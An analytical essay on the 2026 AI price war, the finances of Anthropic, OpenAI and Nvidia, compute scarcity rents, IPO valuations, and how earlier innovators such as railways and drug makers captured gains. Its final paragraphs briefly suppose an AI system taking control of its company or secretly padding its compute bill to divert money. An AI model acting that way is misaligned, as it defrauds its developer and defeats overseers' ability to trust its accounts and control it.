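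| Atomicwork (IT support) | Free credits | Began training new engineers on Codex, but still expected to spend far more on Anthropic's tool |
| A US bank | Twice as many ChatGPT seats for the same $40,000 a year | Took 500 seats, at under $7 each a month |

Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic, which refused to renew an earlier discount unless Replit committed to spending more. The discount saves Replit at least $30 million a year. Whether Replit passes any of those savings on to its users depends on how hard it has to compete with other coding apps.

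These cases show that some large customers respond strongly to price, whatever the OpenRouter trendline suggests. They don't show how common such moves were, because The Information was reporting on customers that OpenAI had won or was trying to win. Parekh also cites corporate spending data from Ramp, a payments company, in which OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level by late October. Over the summer, Anthropic's revenue had been about 50 per cent higher.

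Cursor, another coding company, also shifted work away from Anthropic, but its reasons differed from those of Rippling and Replit. SpaceX, which has its own models, had bought Cursor in June, so Cursor's decision is weaker evidence of price competition.

### Efficiency, subsidy or a fight for customers

Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September that they were passing on savings from greater efficiency. The longer record supports efficiency as the reason for much of the decline in prices. Open-weight models sell for close to what they cost to run, so shrinking margins explain little of their price decline. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given score on the science exam fell about 4.6-fold a year for open-weight models alone, almost as fast as the 5.3-fold for all models. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute a roughly threefold annual fall to better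 algorithms.

They treat the remaining difference between closed and open models as a rough measure of shrinking margins. This difference is small for science, but on the mathematics test the cost fell 11.7-fold for all models and only 4.7-fold for open ones. The statistical ranges overlap so much that competition could account for almost none of the difference or much of it.

Price cuts that come from efficiency should last. Nobody can take back a published model, so customers could still buy that model's level of capability at running cost even if every leading developer went bankrupt. That cost could rise if compute became scarce, and there were signs of scarcity in 2026. According to the Journal's June report in Hindustan Times, OpenAI expected an advantage in a price war because it had secured compute at far lower prices than buyers could get by then.

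Low prices still have a cost for OpenAI, even if old contracts give it cheap compute. Suppose it pays $2 for the compute in a review and could resell that compute for $5. If it sells the review for $4, it records a $2 profit, but it would have made $3 by reselling the compute. Discounts that depend on such contracts may end when the contracts expire.

Some prices could also be too low to cover even the bills. Parekh says that OpenAI expected its compute to cost well over its revenue in 2026, and describes its discounts as sacrificing margins that were already negative to gain market share. But a developer's compute bill includes training and research, so it can lose money overall and still earn something on each task it sells, which means extra customers reduce its losses. A developer that loses money on each task loses more as it gains customers, and will eventually have to raise prices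 or find someone to fund its losses.

Discounts aimed at a rival's customers look more like a fight for market share. Both developers were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) says both needed to show Wall Street a sustainable business. They therefore had reason to want more customers before the sale, and perhaps less reason to keep discounting afterwards.

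A developer can earn back a discount only if it can later raise its price without losing the customer. When Replit moved to OpenAI, the code changes took hours and the products took a few days, less time than Replit had spent negotiating an earlier contract with Anthropic. If OpenAI raised the price, Replit could presumably leave just as quickly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that customers in general have little reason to stay loyal when something better and cheaper is always a few weeks or months away.

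This helps explain OpenAI's conditions for DataCamp. A small code change can switch a program to a different model, but engineers who have learned to work with Codex have built habits and routines around it. If AI developers can tie customers to their tools this way, they could recover the cost of today's discounts by charging higher prices later. Otherwise, customers will keep most of their gains from the price war.

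## Observation: who has been paid so far

Anthropic could cover its 2026 price cuts from its wide margin on each sale, while OpenAI needed investors' money to cover its own cuts. Both companies' accounts also show how much of what customers pay goes directly to the owners of chips and data centres.

### From revenue to operating loss at Anthropic

Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it filed in October. The table shows where that money went, using the cost breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The last three rows are partly estimates.

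| | Amount | Left from each $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | $100 |
| Compute to serve paying customers | $2.38 billion | $85 |
| Partner fees and marketing | about $3.2 billion | $66 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | about $5.9 billion | $30 |
| Staff, share awards and everything else | about $5.5 billion | –$4 |

The last line is an operating loss of $693 million. The partner fees are the cut taken by cloud companies and others that resell Claude. That row also seems to include up to $640 million of compute for free users. A year earlier, only $12 of each $100 of revenue was left after serving costs, and $2 after fees and marketing were also deducted. Revenue then grew 14-fold, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold.

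Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was far larger, at $80.7 billion. But $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares and on similar instruments (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*). The notes became a bigger liability because investors thought the company was worth more. Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in those six months (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). By the end of September, the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.9 billion (CNN Chile, *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*). Investors have therefore paid for very little of what Anthropic's customers have used.

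### How much of the margin is rent

If serving cost is close to marginal cost, Anthropic's markup was about 85 per cent of its price. Under Lerner's rule, a seller that maximizes profit sets a markup that high only if its customers are fairly insensitive to price, with an elasticity of about 1.2. A price war between identical sellers would have cut the markup to almost nothing, so many customers can't have regarded rival models as perfect substitutes for Claude.

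However, the serving cost in the accounts may be well below what the compute was worth. According to the filing, customer demand exceeds the available compute. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Suppose the compute behind $100 of sales cost $15 under an old contract and would cost $40 today. Anthropic would keep $85, while a rival that bought at today's price would keep $60. The $25 difference is a scarcity rent on compute, which Anthropic earns because it signed early.

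The shortage also suggests that Anthropic could have charged more. If so, the customers it did serve kept some of the scarcity rent themselves.

How much of the rest is rent depends on whether research counts as a cost. Rent is about two-thirds of revenue if research isn't counted, but if it is, Anthropic earned no rent in the first half of 2026.

The second calculation is too harsh, because it deducts the cost of research for future models from the sales of existing ones. Anthropic's research spending rose about fivefold over the year, so in the first half of 2025 it can't have been much above $2.3 billion. A year later Anthropic had about $10.8 billion left after serving costs, fees and marketing. If models take roughly a year to earn back the cost of their research, the 2025 research repaid itself more than four times over. But Anthropic is one of the most successful developers, and this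 was its fastest year of growth, so its return is weak evidence of what developers earn as a group.

### The third quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, but its operating result went from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The company blamed this mainly on $5 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. This compute cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year agreements and made up about half of the quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill.

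Compared with the second quarter, Anthropic brought in $5.4 billion more and spent $4.3 billion more on compute. About 80 cents of each extra dollar from customers therefore went to compute suppliers. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter, then fell to about $1.71.

The theory of scarcity rents predicts this when demand outgrows supply, though it is hard to say how much of the $5 billion was rent. If short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, the premium was about $1.7 billion, enough to account for the whole operating loss. Some of that premium pays the supplier for the risk that its chips will sit idle after the contract ends. Anthropic also used part of the extra compute for research, so the 80 cents includes more than the cost of serving customers.

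The loss also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme in which Anthropic matches donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. On its own adjusted measure, which leaves out share awards and some other items, it made a profit of $2.5 billion, but its margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute soon.

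### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has published no comparable filing. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) takes the company's 2025 figures from audited documents leaked to Zitron, who says the Financial Times verified them independently. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats the figures as "reported, not filed".

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. Cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, leaving a gross margin of about 43%, and sales and marketing cost $5.73 billion. Together, these costs slightly exceeded revenue. Research and development cost another $19.18 billion, and the operating loss was $20.92 billion.

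The contrast with Anthropic is recent. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic also had almost nothing left after serving costs, fees and marketing, so neither company's accounts showed any sign of rent. The wide margin appeared only in 2026, and only at Anthropic.

The only figures for the third quarter of 2026 are unaudited ones that OpenAI gave its investors. According to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, revenue rose by roughly half to $10 billion, while the adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. That loss excludes share awards, which came to another $2.6 billion according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue shrank from $1.50 to $1.09, but each extra dollar of revenue still came with about $1.24 of extra cost. The figures don't show whether OpenAI was selling below cost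 to win customers or spending more on research.

The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable either. Anthropic records sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If a customer pays a cloud company $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and $20 of marketing cost, while OpenAI might report $80 of revenue. Anthropic's $66 after fees is therefore better for comparison than its $85.

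Annualised revenue, which scales a recent period's revenue up to a full year, is the least reliable figure. In October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

### The suppliers of compute

Nvidia, which designs most of the AI chips that developers and cloud companies buy, has made the largest profits so far. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

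| Company | Quarter | Revenue | Profit or loss | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August–October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion net profit | Company results |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion operating loss | Filing with the regulator |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss | Investor documents seen by the press |

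Nvidia's profit was more than twice the combined revenue of the two developers. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make. Anthropic's margin after serving costs is higher, but research and other costs used up all of it. Nvidia kept 56 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for its research and its taxes, so its profit is much stronger evidence of rent. The accounts can't show how much of the rent comes from a shortage of chips, which new factories would relieve, and how much comes from Nvidia's lead over rival designers, which new factories would not reduce.

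Nvidia may have to share more of its gains with suppliers. Its commitments to them reached $390 billion in October, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year contracts for memory. If memory is becoming the scarcest part of an AI computer, memory makers can ask for more of what Nvidia now keeps.

Most of Nvidia's income can't have come from people who use AI models. Its data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in a quarter when Anthropic and OpenAI together earned $27 billion. Other companies sell AI services or use chips to improve their own products, but investors, lenders and cloud companies, drawing on their older businesses, supplied a large part of the money and expect AI to repay them later. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the chips, so if AI earns less than these funders expect, they bear most of the loss.

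The biggest cloud companies and similar operators of huge data centres bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter. Their profits from AI developers are harder to measure, because the developers' accounts show payments to the cloud companies but not the cloud companies' costs. Microsoft billed OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, or $1.32 for every dollar that OpenAI took in from its customers. About $10.6 billion of that was for research and development, which Zitron thinks most likely means training. Microsoft had to buy chips and electricity to serve OpenAI, so only part of the $17.2 billion was profit.

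Cloud companies also own shares in the developers. Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on its investment in Anthropic between July and September 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. This was a paper gain, reflecting what new investors had paid for Anthropic's shares rather than money Anthropic had earned. Microsoft owned 27 per cent of OpenAI, whose losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in one quarter.

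When Anthropic went public in November 2026, seven of its suppliers and their partners bought another $26 billion of its shares privately. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. If a supplier puts $1 billion into Anthropic and Anthropic spends $1 billion on that supplier's chips, the supplier has in effect exchanged chips for shares. Its accounts show an ordinary sale, but its actual earnings depend on what the shares turn out to be worth.

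### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has also committed to buying compute for up to ten years. Published totals for these commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because they cover different contracts.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $630 billion (Tully) | Seven contracts for computing services and leased equipment |
| $782–807 billion (Tom's Hardware) | Those contracts, more than $20 billion of AMD hardware, and an estimated $125–150 billion of Google-designed chips for 2028 to 2031 |
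| $895.4 billion (Anthropic's amended filing) | All purchase and lease commitments, including some from after September |

Muppidi and Hirsch's figure of up to $807 billion matches the top of the middle range. All these totals mix minimum payments with maximum ones. The contract with SpaceXAI, for example, is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Tully calculates that 70 per cent of his $630 billion, or $441 billion, cannot be cancelled.

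About $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the year after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion. So even if the company spent all its revenue on compute, it would have to keep growing or draw on its cash to pay that year's bill. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that the company needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

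The contracts determine who bears the risk if the value of compute changes. If compute gets scarcer, Anthropic can use what it bought at the old price and keep the difference, as it seems to have done in early 2026. If a glut drives the price down, Anthropic still owes the old price, and rivals that waited to buy can undercut it. The suppliers get paid either way unless Anthropic goes bankrupt.

The total also doesn't measure what suppliers will gain. Part of it will pay for chips, buildings and electricity, and some of the chip money will go to Nvidia or the companies that make its memory.

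### What customers have kept

None of these accounts includes the customers' gain. Economists can estimate it by asking people how much they would need to be paid to go without a product, a method often used for free services. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans this about generative AI tools, and users wanted an average of $98 to give the tools up for a month. Multiplied by 12 months and about 82 million users, this comes to roughly $97 billion of consumer surplus for 2024.

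In the same year, OpenAI took in $3.7 billion. Anthropic took in about $0.4 billion, judging from the growth rate in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. If the estimate is right, American users alone kept more than 20 times what the two companies collected worldwide. Google, Microsoft and others also earned money from such tools, so the true ratio is lower.

People find it hard to price something they have never had to give up, and a few very high answers can raise the average a lot. But even if the survey overstated the surplus tenfold, users would still have kept more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic took in. The survey measures the value of having any AI tool, rather than a particular one. A user who wants $98 to give up every tool might pay very little to keep one chatbot, because another would do nearly as well.

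The estimate also dates from a time when many people used AI for free and developers had little revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI earned about $27 billion, much of it from businesses. Financial Express reports that the same group of Anthropic customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 over twelve months. Many can reduce or cancel their spending at any time, so they presumably expect the work to be worth at least what they pay.

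Nobody has observed how much Anthropic's customers would have bought at higher prices, so their gain beyond what they paid can only be estimated. If Anthropic chose its most profitable price in the first half of 2026, its 85 per cent margin implies an elasticity of demand of about 1.2 at that price. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises further, customers gained about $7 billion, half of what Anthropic had left after serving costs. If the elasticity stays at 1.2 at all higher prices, they gained about $95 billion.

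Competition may force businesses that buy AI to pass their savings on to their own customers, so low reported profits from AI would be weak evidence that it had created little value.

The largest customers can also bargain for discounts that ordinary subscribers cannot get, especially when a rival developer is competing for their business. Five unnamed companies accounted for about 25 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each.

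### What investors expect developers to keep

Anthropic sold its first shares to the public at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* values the company at about $1.3 trillion, based on the closing price and outstanding shares. Including shares that staff and others are entitled to receive later, the value was about $1.8 trillion. The second figure is better for working out how much the company would have to earn, because those later shares will also have a claim on its profits.

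A simple formula connects such a value with profits. If investors want a yearly return $r$, and profits will grow at a rate $g$ forever, then

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{next year's profit}}{r - g}$$

The table assumes that investors want a return of 10 per cent a year and that shareholders can eventually receive all the profit. In the second row, Anthropic earns nothing for shareholders for five years. The last row uses the ratio of Nvidia's market value ($3.6 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*) to four times its latest quarterly profit.

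| Assumption | Yearly profit for $1.3 trillion | Yearly profit for $1.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Profits start next year and grow 3% a year | $91 billion | $126 billion |
| Profits start in the sixth year and grow 3% a year | $147 billion | $203 billion |
| Profits start next year and grow 7% a year | $39 billion | $54 billion |
| Same ratio of value to profit as Nvidia | $94 billion | $131 billion |

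Anthropic held about $240 billion in cash and short-term investments after the sale. Treating that as a separate asset would lower the figures by 13 to 18 per cent, but the company will spend much of the money on compute. Its annualized adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $10 billion, so most of the rows require profits to grow roughly tenfold or more.

World output is well over $100 trillion a year. If AI raised it by 5 per cent, one company's yearly profit of $150 billion would be at most 3 per cent of the gain. A company could therefore be valued at $1.8 trillion even if customers, suppliers and others kept nearly all the value that AI creates.

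The valuation doesn't show that investors expect a monopoly either. A developer could make $150 billion by selling $300 billion of AI work and keeping half as profit, or by selling $1.5 trillion and keeping a tenth. The shares would be worth the same, but customers would pay a far smaller markup in the second case. Some of the profit would also be an ordinary return on shareholders' investment rather than rent.

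Analysts have to make their own assumptions about revenue and margins. In June 2026 the research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 per cent. It estimated that a margin below 35 per cent would cut fair value by 70 to 81 per cent. On that model, investors are betting heavily that competition won't push prices close to cost.

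Growth is just as uncertain. A Morningstar analyst quoted in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) notes that radios spread from about 10 to 90 per cent of American homes within a decade, while washing machines took several decades. In the formula, raising $g$ from 3 to 7 per cent more than doubles the value of the same profit, which is a bigger effect than most plausible changes in markup would have.

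Anthropic's value also depends on investors' mood. If they accept a return of 9 per cent instead of 10, the profit in the first row supports a value 17 per cent higher, which is as much as the shares rose on their first day. In early October, prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to about $1.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and then to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after a sharp, market-wide fall in technology shares on 5 November.

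OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at about the same time. The two valuations might mean that investors expect both companies to do well. They could also mean that investors expect only one to survive, with equal odds for each, and the survivor to be worth about $2.5 trillion.

A share price also reflects only the futures in which shareholders get paid. A 10 per cent chance that Anthropic becomes worth $18 trillion, and a 90 per cent chance that it becomes worth nothing, would justify the same $1.8 trillion valuation today as a safe and moderately profitable business. If a superintelligent system took control of the company, or a government seized it, the shares could be worthless however much the system produced. We therefore can't use the price to estimate how large the gains would be in those cases or who would receive them.

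## History: what share of the gains earlier innovators kept

Developers could justify their share prices while keeping only a small part of the value AI creates, and a small part is what earlier innovators usually got. The economist William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American businesses kept about 2.2 per cent of the gains from new technology between 1948 and 2001. He counted only profits above an ordinary return on investment and risk. The 2.2 per cent is therefore economic rent, and it leaves out whatever firms earned to cover the cost of their research. (Joseph Schumpeter, after whom Nordhaus named these profits, had argued that temporary profits are what motivate innovators.)

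### How Nordhaus got 2.2 per cent

Nordhaus measured the total gain by productivity growth, meaning the extra output businesses get from the same inputs. If a firm's costs fall by $100 and it charges buyers $93 less, buyers get $93 of the gain and the firm keeps $7. The more of the gain firms keep, the more profits across the economy should rise after a burst of productivity growth. Nordhaus used data on American business outside farming to estimate the share that firms kept.

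His result depends on how much of the gain innovators capture at first, which he put at about 7 per cent, and how fast imitation erodes their share, which he put at about 20 per cent a year. The first number came from the data, but the second was largely a judgement. In a simplified version of his model, the innovator's share of the whole gain is

$$a \times \frac{r}{r+d}$$

where $a$ is the fraction captured at first, $d$ is the yearly rate of erosion, and $r$ is the discount rate minus the growth rate of the gain. An $r$ of about 9 per cent reproduces his figure.

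Suppose an invention saves $100 a year forever. Discounted at 9 per cent a year, those savings are worth about $1,110 today. The innovator gets $7 in the first year, about $5.70 in the second and less each year after that. The innovator's share is worth about $24 today, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

| Captured at first | Lost to imitation each year | Innovator's share of the whole gain |
|---|---|---|
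| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 5% | 32% |

An innovator with a short lead keeps a small share of the gains, even if it captures all of them at first. The first seller of AI contract reviews took all $55 of the extra surplus. If an equally good open-weight model had arrived six months later, roughly how far open-weight models lagged in mid-2026, and ended the seller's profits, the seller would have kept only about 4 per cent of the gain over time.

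### How far to trust the estimate

Productivity and profits both rise in a boom, even without new inventions, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra profit comes from innovation. The total gain also includes improvements that no firm could have charged for. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the paper's publisher, NBER, contrasts weather forecasting, where forecasters capture nothing, with patented drugs, where the owner can keep a large share. A company deciding whether to develop a drug would learn little from an average of the two.

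Economy-wide profits also leave out transfers between firms. If an online marketplace gains $10 billion and the shops it displaces lose $9 billion, total profits rise by only $1 billion. The marketplace's owners could become very rich without changing Nordhaus's figure much.

Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised* (2005), added estimates for major industries and again found that producers captured only a tiny fraction of the gains. According to a summary by Buteau, the revised estimates were that innovators at first captured about 10 per cent of the gains, or 6 per cent for fast-growing technology firms. After the same erosion and discounting, those shares fall to 3.1 and 1.9 per cent of the whole gain.

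The alchemist in the title learns to turn lead into gold and expects to get rich at today's gold price. But once others learn the trick, gold becomes as cheap as lead. Nordhaus thought that investors had made this mistake with technology shares in the 1990s.

His estimate suggests how much AI would have to be worth to justify the valuations of late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were together worth about $3 trillion. If that were 2.2 per cent of the gain from AI, the whole gain would be worth nearly $140 trillion today, or more than $12 trillion a year, which is roughly a tenth of world output. The required gain is smaller because some of the $3 trillion is cash, but larger because Nvidia, Google and others also expect to profit from AI. Investors must therefore expect either an enormous gain or a larger share of it than innovators have usually kept.

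In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers find that the benefits of innovation are many times its cost, even on conservative assumptions. If a country spends 2.7 per cent of its income on research each year, and each year's research permanently raises income by 1.8 per cent, the benefit is about 13 times the cost at a discount rate of 5 per cent. Innovators who paid for all of this research would have to collect about 7.5 per cent of the benefit to break even, which is more than three times the rent that Nordhaus found.

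### Railways made other people rich

Investors in American railways seem to have kept only a small share of the gains, even though railways were expensive to build and many towns had only one. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) estimate that the railways produced a yearly return to society of 48 per cent on the capital invested in them by 1890, while their own investors got 3.5 per cent.

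| Yearly gain from American railways, 1890 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income of the railways' shareholders and lenders | $285 million |
| Higher value of farmland, as a yearly sum | $414 million |
| Higher productivity in the rest of the economy | $3,204 million |

Railway investors captured about 7 per cent of the gain. Excluding interest on debt, which made up most of their income, their share was below 2 per cent. Their total return, including interest, was 3.5 per cent, less than half the average mortgage rate of 8 per cent, so railways as a whole earned no obvious economic rent.

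The productivity gain came from businesses that used the railways. Manufacturers in the typical county spent about $80 on labour, materials and capital for every $100 of goods they sold. So a railway that let a factory sell another $100 of goods added about $20 of value beyond the cost of the inputs. The railway could charge for carrying the goods, but it could not collect most of that $20.

The 7 per cent depends on how many people would have lived in the United States without railways. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's main estimate assumes that the population would have been 66 per cent smaller, because fewer people would have immigrated. If the population had been the same, productivity would have been 5.5 per cent lower without railways, instead of 26.7 per cent. Investors' share then rises to about 21 per cent, if the gain to landowners stays as in the table. That is far more than 2.2 per cent,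 but most of the gain still goes to others.

Leunig (2005), in *Time is Money*, estimates that by 1912 trains also brought passengers in England and Wales a gain worth 6.5 per cent of national income. Leunig calculates that the same journeys would have taken an extra five billion hours a year without trains, and that the value of this time plus the savings on fares comes to 13.6 per cent of national income. The estimated gain is lower because people would have travelled much less without trains.

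To see why the two figures differ, suppose a trip costs £1 in fares and time by train and £4 by other means. The first method counts a saving of £3 on every trip. But if people would make only a quarter as many trips at £4, the other three-quarters of today's trips are worth less than £4 to them, and the average gain is about £1.40 a trip.

Early British railway investors did not keep comparable gains. *Railways as Patient Capital* (Lewis and Offer, 2022) describes how speculators in the 1830s and 1840s wiped out their own windfall profits by building more railways than the country needed. Passengers went on using the track. A glut of data centres could benefit AI customers in the same way, although chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than railway embankments.

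### Drugs and software

Drug companies can use patents to block imitators, a legal protection that railways lacked. Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor brought in about $9.6 billion in 2011, the year its main American patent protection ended. In 2012, with cheap copies on sale, it brought in about $3.9 billion. The drug was no harder to copy before the patent expired, so most of the earlier revenue depended on patent protection.

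However, a profitable patent doesn't always give its owner a large share of the gain. In *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?* (2006), Tomas Philipson and Anupam Jena estimated that the companies behind HIV drugs captured only about 5 per cent of the drugs' social value. The drugs were expensive and very profitable, but the extra years of life were worth far more than patients and insurers paid.

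Slow imitation can't explain a share that small. If a patent protects 12 years of sales and profits end when it expires, the owner's overall share is still about two-thirds of its initial share. HIV drug makers must therefore have captured a small share from the start. A superintelligent system that cured diseases could make its developer extremely rich and still leave patients with nearly all the benefit.

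Microsoft has kept high profits for much longer than a patent lasts. Its net profit was 41% of revenue in the year to June 2000 and 36% in the year to June 2025. Windows was hard to displace because programmers wrote software for the system with the most users, and users chose the system with the most software. Economists call this a network effect, and unlike a patent, it has no expiry date. A rival that copied every feature would still have lacked the programs other companies had written for Windows. Microsoft also used the profits from Windows and Office to build a cloud business, so Windows alone doesn't explain its high margin in 2025.

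Railways, drugs and software all have large fixed costs, so those costs alone can't explain why some owners did better than others. Patents limited substitutes for drugs, and network effects did the same for software, but a railway's rivals could often build competing lines. Neither patents nor network effects have protected AI developers much so far. Access to compute is the closest thing they have to a lasting barrier.

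### Have dominant firms been keeping more?

Nordhaus's data end in 2001, and dominant firms may have become better at keeping their gains since then. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that the average markup at publicly traded American firms rose from 21 per cent of marginal cost in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. The typical firm's markup hardly changed. Most of the rise came from firms with already high markups raising them further or gaining market share.

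Accounts don't report marginal cost, so De Loecker and colleagues inferred the markup from

$$\frac{\text{price}}{\text{marginal cost}} = \theta \times \frac{\text{sales}}{\text{spending on variable inputs}}$$

where $\theta$ is the percentage by which output rises if the firm uses 1 per cent more of those inputs. Suppose a firm sells $100 of goods, spends $60 on production and $30 on overheads such as research and marketing, and $\theta$ is 0.85. Its markup is 42 per cent. If production costs fall to $45 and overheads rise to $45, the markup more than doubles to 89 per cent, but profit is still $10.

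James Traina (2018), in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?*, counted selling and administrative costs as variable inputs too, and most of the increase disappeared. De Loecker and colleagues reply that profits also rose, from about 1 to 8 per cent of sales, so higher overheads can't be the whole explanation. How profitable Anthropic looks similarly depends on how its research costs are classified.

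Steve Bond and colleagues (2021), in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic*, raise a more basic problem. Most accounts show a firm's revenue but not how many units it sold, and researchers can't reliably estimate $\theta$ without that number. So the direction of the trend in markups is more believable than its exact size.

Stronger competition can also raise average markups. Suppose an efficient firm makes a product for $5, its rivals make it for $9, and all charge $10. If the efficient firm has half the sales, the average markup over cost is 56 per cent. If that firm then cuts its price to $9.50 and takes 90 per cent of sales, the average markup rises to 82 per cent, even though most customers pay less.

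*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that labour's share of income fell most in industries where sales became more concentrated, mainly because business moved to firms that already paid out a smaller share in wages. If these firms grew because they were better than their rivals, some of their extra profit is a reward for that advantage and should shrink if rivals catch up. It could last if dominant firms can buy or block their rivals.

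Innovators would still keep only a minority of the gains even if they captured much more at first. If their initial share were 21 per cent, three times Nordhaus's estimate, and that share still shrank by 20 per cent a year, they would keep 6.5 per cent of the total.

### Where the comparison with AI could fail

These shares all come from inventions that could not improve themselves, do most human jobs or pursue their own aims. If AI differs much in these respects, the shares do not support the expectation that competition will leave developers with little.

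Locomotives did not design better locomotives, as AI systems might, so imitators had time to catch up. If an AI system's lead grew instead of shrinking, how fast past innovators' profits eroded on average would not help predict its developer's profits. Suppose a developer captures 7 per cent of the gain, as in Nordhaus's estimate, for two years and then pulls so far ahead that it captures everything. At the same discount rate, it ends up with about 85 per cent of the total, even though an observer would have seen nothing unusual in the first two years.

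A technology that replaces labour changes who gets the gains that innovators don't keep. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that, with the population held fixed, American workers would have been about a third worse off without railways. Cheaper transport helped factories expand, which required more workers. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, expects AI to resemble electricity, whose largest benefits arose in the industries that used it. But he also describes AI as synthetic labour, which firms can copy almost instantly.

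A factory that can expand by renting more compute has less reason to hire. Developers might then keep as little as earlier innovators did, with most of the rest going to the owners of chips, energy and land. Railways are a partial precedent, because American landowners' yearly gain from them in 1890 was larger than the income of all railway investors.

In the 1860s, insiders at the Union Pacific railway awarded inflated construction contracts to Crédit Mobilier, a company they controlled. The railway recorded the overcharge as a building cost, so its accounts understated what the insiders had gained. Congress investigated after a newspaper exposed the scheme in 1872, and the insiders could not stop the investigation. Unlike a railway, an AI system might be able to divert money itself. If it padded its compute bill, its developer would look less profitable, and an economist might wrongly conclude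 that customers had received the difference.
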